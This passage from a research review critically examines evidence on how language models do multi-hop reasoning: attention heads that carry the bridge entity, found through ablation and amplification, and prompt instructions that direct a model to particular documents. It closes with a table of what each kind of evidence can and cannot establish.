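To narrow this down, researchers could patch the original run by copying in the hidden state at "Pastorum" from the swapped run, then check whether the answer becomes "Castel Gandolfo". If it does, that state can determine which biography the model uses, at least if the patch comes before the layers that retrieve the place of death. If it doesn't, the information may have reached the answer by another route.

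### Bridge Routing Heads

Kim and colleagues used ablation, amplification and decoding to search for attention heads that carry the bridge entity. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B closed-book questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In one question, the models had to name the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship, where the bridge is Canada and the answer is Ottawa.

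They used only questions for which the model knew both single facts and failed two shortcut versions, one without Harper's name and one without the words "country of citizenship". For each of the 5,120 heads in a model, they then estimated how much the head mattered under three conditions:

| Condition | Example | Does the model have to infer the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | What is Stephen Harper's country of citizenship? | yes |
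| Two hops | What is the capital of that country? (described, not named) | yes |
| Second hop | What is the capital of Canada? | no |

The importance *I* of a head comes from the gradient of the model's loss when the head's output changes slightly. The Bridge Routing Score is

$$\text{BRS}(h)=z(I_{\text{first}})+z(I_{\text{two}})-z(I_{\text{second}}),$$

where *z* means subtracting the average over all heads and dividing by the standard deviation.

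The score doesn't fully exclude heads that matter under all three conditions. A head with values of 2, 3 and 0 scores 5, as does one with 5, 5 and 5. Kim and colleagues also tried subtracting the second-hop term twice, which would give the second head a score of 0. This version selected fewer heads and kept only 27% to 28% of the original ones. Many of the original heads may therefore also matter when the question names the bridge.

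Kim and colleagues took the highest-scoring heads in each language and kept those that appeared in all five lists. They then ablated each of these heads individually and kept only those whose ablation made the right answer less likely. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. They called these heads Bridge Routing Heads, along with separate sets for each language other than English.

The table shows the effect of ablating all the general heads together, and of doubling their output on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in the other language. The loss is the negative log probability of the right answer.

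| Model and language | Rise in loss after ablation | Compared with random heads | Failures corrected by amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 2.07 | 39 times | 41.0% |
| Llama, Chinese | 1.98 | 41 times | 51.5% |
| Llama, Japanese | 1.68 | 42 times | 51.7% |
| Llama, Spanish | 1.87 | 45 times | 36.9% |
| Qwen, Korean | 1.15 | 83 times | 23.0% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 1.02 | 52 times | 31.7% |
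| Qwen, Japanese | 0.92 | 75 times | 12.0% |
| Qwen, Spanish | 0.84 | 89 times | 34.8% |

A rise of 2.07 divides the probability of the right answer by about eight, and a rise of 0.84 divides it by a little over two. The ratios, which range from 39 to 89, are a misleading guide to which effects are largest. The smallest rise has the highest ratio because random heads had almost no effect on Qwen in Spanish.

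The models clearly depend on these heads, but the earlier filter had removed heads whose individual ablation did no harm. The comparison with unfiltered random heads is therefore biased toward showing more harm from ablating the selected heads. Kim and colleagues did not run the ablated models on single-hop questions or a general test, so some of the effect could be general damage to the models.

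Amplifying the heads corrected 45% of the failures in Llama on average, compared with 10% for random heads. In Qwen, the figures were 25% and 5%. Both models had the relevant knowledge, since they answered the same questions correctly in English, so the result is good evidence that the heads can help a model use knowledge it already has.

Amplification also made some correct answers wrong. With the output doubled, Llama still correctly answered 89.5% of the questions in other languages that it had originally got right, and Qwen 87.3%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test in English, doubling the general heads' output lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in Llama and 0.5 in Qwen, but the test used just 194 questions.

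Kim and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they give these heads too little weight. Their own measurements make this less convincing, since the size of the general heads' output differed by no more than about 1% between successes and failures. They acknowledge that the output might instead point in the wrong direction. If so, stronger output helps for some reason other than making up for a weak signal.

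The decoding evidence, which covers only the language-specific heads, is weaker still. A head passed the Patchscopes check if the bridge appeared in any of its trials. In one trial, the question was about the founder of the company that developed Windows Update. According to the decoder's output, Samsung made a computer running Windows XP Pro, and Microsoft created Windows XP Pro. This counted as finding the bridge, Microsoft, but the decoder could have produced that name from "Windows" alone.

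When Kim and colleagues required at least three successes, the number of language-specific heads fell from 59 to 14 in Llama and from 184 to 71 in Qwen. Even these successes describe the hidden state of a whole layer, so they can't show that a particular head carries the bridge entity. A bridge swap would help test this. If researchers replaced the heads' output for Harper with their output for a French politician, and the answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Paris", that would show that the heads carry information about the country.

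### Telling the model which documents to read

Instructions in a prompt can change which parts of the input a model attends to without directly altering its internals. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier used a method called Multi-Focus Attention Instruction, which adds a sentence beginning "The answer is in Document X and Document Y" to the prompt. A matched instruction names the two supporting documents, and a misleading one usually names two distractors.

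The test used two-hop MuSiQue questions and NeoQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. Each prompt contained two supporting documents and 16 distractors. The supporting documents were among the first six, the middle six or the last six.

Matched instructions helped most on MuSiQue. With both supporting documents in the middle, accuracy rose by 7.8 to 12.1 points in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On NeoQA, the largest gain at any position was 6.4 points, and several gains were too small to distinguish from chance. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, shows both effects on 600 MuSiQue questions:

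| Place of the supporting documents | No instruction | Matched | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 38.2% | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| Middle six | 32.0% | 44.4% | 21.1% |
| Last six | 32.8% | 44.7% | 28.7% |

Partly correct instructions also helped. When the supporting documents were in the first and middle groups, the 32B model scored 30.5% without an instruction and 35.8% when the instruction named one supporting document and one distractor. It scored 14.0% when the instruction named two distractors.

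Zhang, Meng and Collier interpret the gains as evidence that models often fail because they overlook a document rather than because they can't combine the facts. That is probably part of the explanation, but a matched instruction also makes combining easier, since it reduces 18 candidate documents to two. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the gains as an upper limit on the effect of overlooked documents.

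The attention measurements support the interpretation only weakly. With matched instructions, attention in Qwen2.5 7B moved towards the supporting documents. But each average used 100 examples, selected with priority for cases where the instruction turned a wrong answer into a right one, and excluded cases where it did the reverse.

Misleading instructions lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but had little effect on NeoQA, where accuracy sometimes rose slightly. Zhang, Meng and Collier suggest that MuSiQue questions need a chain, in which the model uses the first document to work out what to look for in the second, while NeoQA questions often need facts that the model can find separately. But one of their NeoQA questions has a bridge. It refers to someone who regretted a delay, and the model has to identify her in one article to find her statement in another. They acknowledge that NeoQA's answer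 options may also help the model recover from the misleading instructions.

A misleading instruction makes a false claim and also tells the model to look elsewhere. The MuSiQue prompt allows the model to report that the answer isn't in the documents, so a model that follows the instruction might read only the two distractors and report that the answer is missing. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that the instruction kept the model from connecting the two hops.

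Qwen3-8B stayed accurate despite misleading instructions when it wrote out its reasoning at length before answering, which took about six times as many tokens on NeoQA as its normal mode. Matched instructions improved its MuSiQue scores by 2.6 to 5.3 points in the reasoning mode and by 3.0 to 8.6 points in the normal mode. Reasoning presumably lets the model check the named documents and return to the others. However, only one model was compared in both modes, and its robustness doesn't show which bridge entities it used.

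Ministral 8B scored 29.7% with both supporting documents among the first six, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each place. Zhang, Meng and Collier call this the weakest link effect, because accuracy with the documents split is close to accuracy in the worse position. This could mean that both documents matter, but the same pattern could also arise if only the last-hop document mattered and it was the one in the middle. Swapping the two documents would show which explanation is right.

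### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| High attention to the bridge | A head gives the bridge more weight than comparable names | The information identifies the bridge or affects the answer |
| Bridge decoded from a hidden state | The state contains the bridge, or enough information for the decoder to derive it | Later layers use it |
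| High attribution score | The method links the text to the output | The model combined the facts correctly |
| Ablation | The model needs the component for some answers | What the component does, or that a component without an effect is unimportant |
| Activation patching | A state carries information that can change the answer | The model normally relies on that state alone |
| Amplification | More output from a component can correct some errors | Weak output caused those errors |
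| Bridge swap in the documents | The answer depends on which entity the first passage names | Where in the model this happens |
| Broken chain in the documents | The model can give an answer without a valid connection | The model uses the same shortcut when the chain is intact |
| Instructions to read certain documents | Accuracy depends on which documents the prompt points to | The model connects the documents through the bridge |
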